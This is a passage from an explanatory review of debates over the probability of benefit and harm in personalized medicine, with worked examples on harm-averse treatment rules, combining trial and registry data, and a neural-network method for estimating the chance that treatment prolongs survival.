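They test a rule that weighs harm against benefit. Suppose that, in the spirit of "first, do no harm", doctors treat only if the probability of benefit is more than three times the probability of harm. For men, 49% is less than three times 21%, so the doctors withhold the drug and 21% of men survive instead of 49%. (The rule resembles one in a 2020 blog post by Mueller and Pearl, which counted harm twice. Their 2022 paper says only that the risk to men is a cause for concern.)

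Dawid and Senn also doubt that the two probabilities describe anything real. A patient has a definite outcome under a treatment she never received only if the future is already fixed, and even then nobody has the information to predict it.

In Mueller and Pearl's example of men and women, the marker they want to find is a man's own preference. Every man who wants the drug would die without it, and every man who refuses it would die on it. What a patient would choose if left alone is a characteristic, like age, and a doctor can ask about it. The doctor should follow the man's wishes, and 70% of men would then survive, as they already do in ordinary care.

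The same holds for the invented drug. The trial alone would lead a hospital to stop using it, but the trial and the records together show that patients whose doctors would prescribe the drug have a 74% chance of surviving with it and a 60% chance without it. The hospital should keep prescribing the drug as before, and it can reach this conclusion without knowing the probability of benefit.

Exact figures like those for the men are rare. Dawid and Senn show that the upper and lower limits are equal only if knowing a patient's preference makes at least one of the two outcomes certain. Combining the data also requires trial participants and registry patients to be alike, which Dawid and Senn consider very unlikely. They cite TARGET, an arthritis trial (unrelated to the reporting guideline) whose two halves followed nearly identical protocols. Patients in the two halves differed from the start,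 and their results differed even among those taking the same drug.

Mueller and Pearl (2023), in *Personalized Decision Making under Concurrent-Controlled RCT Data*, partly answer this objection. They derive limits on the probability of benefit for analysts who trust only the difference between a trial's two groups, not the survival rate in each. For the invented drug, combining the −15-point difference with the registry data leaves the upper limit at 15.2% but returns the lower limit to zero.

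### Two treatments with the same average effect

The dispute is easier to judge with two invented treatments for a disease that half of untreated patients survive.

| Per 1,000 patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Saved | 100 | 300 |
| Killed | 0 | 200 |
| Alive | 600 | 600 |
| Alive if doctors could avoid every harm | 600 | 800 |

A patient who has to choose today, with no other information, has a 60% chance of surviving with either treatment A or treatment B. On Dawid and Senn's view, she has no reason to prefer one. Under a rule that counts harm three times as much as benefit, she should accept A and refuse B, even if B is the only treatment available. If 1,000 patients refused B in that situation, 100 more of them would die than if they had taken it.

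For the immediate choice, Dawid and Senn have the better argument. A patient who cares about surviving gains nothing by refusing B, because she can't tell whether she is one of the people it would kill. The woman with the lung tumour also needs to know her chance of survival under each treatment, given everything her doctor can find out about her.

The probability of harm matters more to researchers. A test that identified the patients B would kill could raise survival to 80%, while no test could raise survival with A above 60%. A large probability of harm is therefore a reason to study a treatment further. Researchers could not distinguish A from B through trials comparing each treatment with no treatment, but they might be able to with health records. If 70% of patients survived in a hospital where doctors chose who got B, then B must kill at least 10% of patients, since treating everyone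 would leave 60% alive.

### Whether causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one

Some people would still refuse B because they think it is worse for a doctor to kill a patient than to let one die. Sarvet and Stensrud question whether medical ethics requires refusing B. When trials find two treatments equally good, doctors may use either, even though some patients who get one would have done better on the other. A doctor who follows the accepted standard of care has not broken the rule against doing harm.

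Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) show in *Russian roulette* how the idea can go wrong. A player must fire either a gun that kills with probability 1/6 or one that kills with probability 1/7. If the two outcomes are independent, switching to the safer gun saves the player with probability 6/42 and kills him with probability 5/42. Under a rule that counts harm twice as heavily as benefit, he should keep the more dangerous gun.

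They compare this with two snakebite antidotes. One fails in the one in six patients who have a certain genetic condition, and the other fails in the one in seven who have a different condition. The odds are the same as with the guns, but switching antidotes would kill particular people whom the old one would have saved, so reluctance to switch makes more sense. For the guns, they recommend calculating the chance of surviving each one before weighing gains against losses, and the rule then favours the safer gun.

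Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend counting harm more heavily. They prove that such preferences are consistent if they apply to pairs of outcomes, one for each option, instead of only to the outcome that occurs. They apply the roulette numbers to a judge who can release a defendant or set cash bail. Bail lowers the rate of rearrest from 17% to 14%, but it causes some rearrests that release would have avoided. A judge might reasonably put more weight on those and release the defendant. However, a judge could reach the same decision without counterfactuals by treating detention as bad in itself.

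Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, point out that a harm-averse doctor may not need the exact probability of harm. In the trial above, where survival is 49% with the drug and 21% without, a doctor who weights harm three times as heavily as benefit would treat if the probability of harm is below 14%. In one of Dawid and Senn's examples, the trial and records together put that probability between 0 and 12%, which is low enough to treat.

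In another example, the probability of harm is between 0 and 16%, which leaves the decision open. Watson and Beckers then assume that the drug never lowers any patient's chance of recovery. A patient can still do worse with the drug by chance, so the probability of harm isn't zero, but its upper limit drops to 11.5% and the rule recommends treatment.

In both cases, the rule gives the same advice as Dawid and Senn's. Data can show that a generally helpful treatment harms some people only if it lowers average survival among the patients who would choose it or among those who would avoid it. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, prove that looking for harm with counterfactuals always leads to the same finding as looking for it with average effects. A doctor who finds such harm can ask patients which treatment they would choose and use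 the average effect for people who give that answer.

### The probability of living longer with treatment

So far, survival has meant whether a patient is alive at a fixed date. For survival times, the probability of benefit becomes the chance that a patient would live longer with the treatment than without it. This chance also depends on how the two survival times are related in the same person.

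Suppose women with a certain tumour are equally likely to live one, two, three or four years after radiotherapy, and equally likely to live two, three, four or five years after surgery. Surgery adds one year on average, but the share of women who would live longer with it depends on which radiotherapy and surgery survival times belong to the same woman.

| How the two times relate | Longer with surgery | The same | Shorter with surgery |
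|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery adds one year for every woman | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The two times are unrelated | 62.5% | 18.75% | 18.75% |
| Surgery adds four years for one woman in four and nothing for the rest | 25% | 75% | 0% |

A trial would produce the same two survival curves in all three cases, however many women it enrolled.

*Surv-IPTB* (Utkin, Kogan and Konstantinov, 2026) presents a neural network that estimates this probability for patients with given characteristics. The network pairs treated patients with untreated ones, records who lived longer in each pair, and gives more weight to pairs that resemble the patient in question.

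Censoring makes some comparisons uncertain. Suppose a treated patient left the study after two years and an untreated one died after three. If 80% of treated patients survive two years and 60% survive three, the treated patient had a 75% (60/80) chance of outliving the untreated one, and the pair counts as three quarters of a win. The network can also learn these values during training. It leaves out pairs in which both patients were censored.

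These pairs consist of two different people, so the method estimates the chance that a treated patient would outlive a similar untreated one. This equals the chance that treatment would prolong a given patient's life only if her survival times with and without treatment are unrelated once her recorded characteristics are taken into account. Utkin and colleagues acknowledge that they assume this and that the data cannot confirm it. They also assume consistency, positivity and no unmeasured confounding, and their method does not allow censoring to depend on patients' characteristics.

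The assumption that the two times are unrelated is hard to believe for most diseases, because a hidden trait such as fitness would affect survival under either treatment. It also makes some results hard to interpret. If a treatment had no effect on anyone, a treated patient would still outlive a similar untreated one about half the time, so the method would give about a 50% probability of living longer with the treatment. It would also give about 50% for a treatment that lengthened half of patients' lives and shortened the other half's by the same amount.

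Utkin and colleagues tested the network on simulated survival times, including one dataset with real people's characteristics. With 30% of patients censored, its AUC on that dataset was 0.91, compared with 0.84 for the best alternative. On data with a simple linear pattern, a Cox model with treatment as an input had a higher AUC than the network, 0.97 compared with 0.94. Simulations cannot show how the two survival times relate in real patients, so Utkin and colleagues suggest repeating the estimate under different assumptions about that relationship. For the women in the table, the estimates would range from 25% to 100%.
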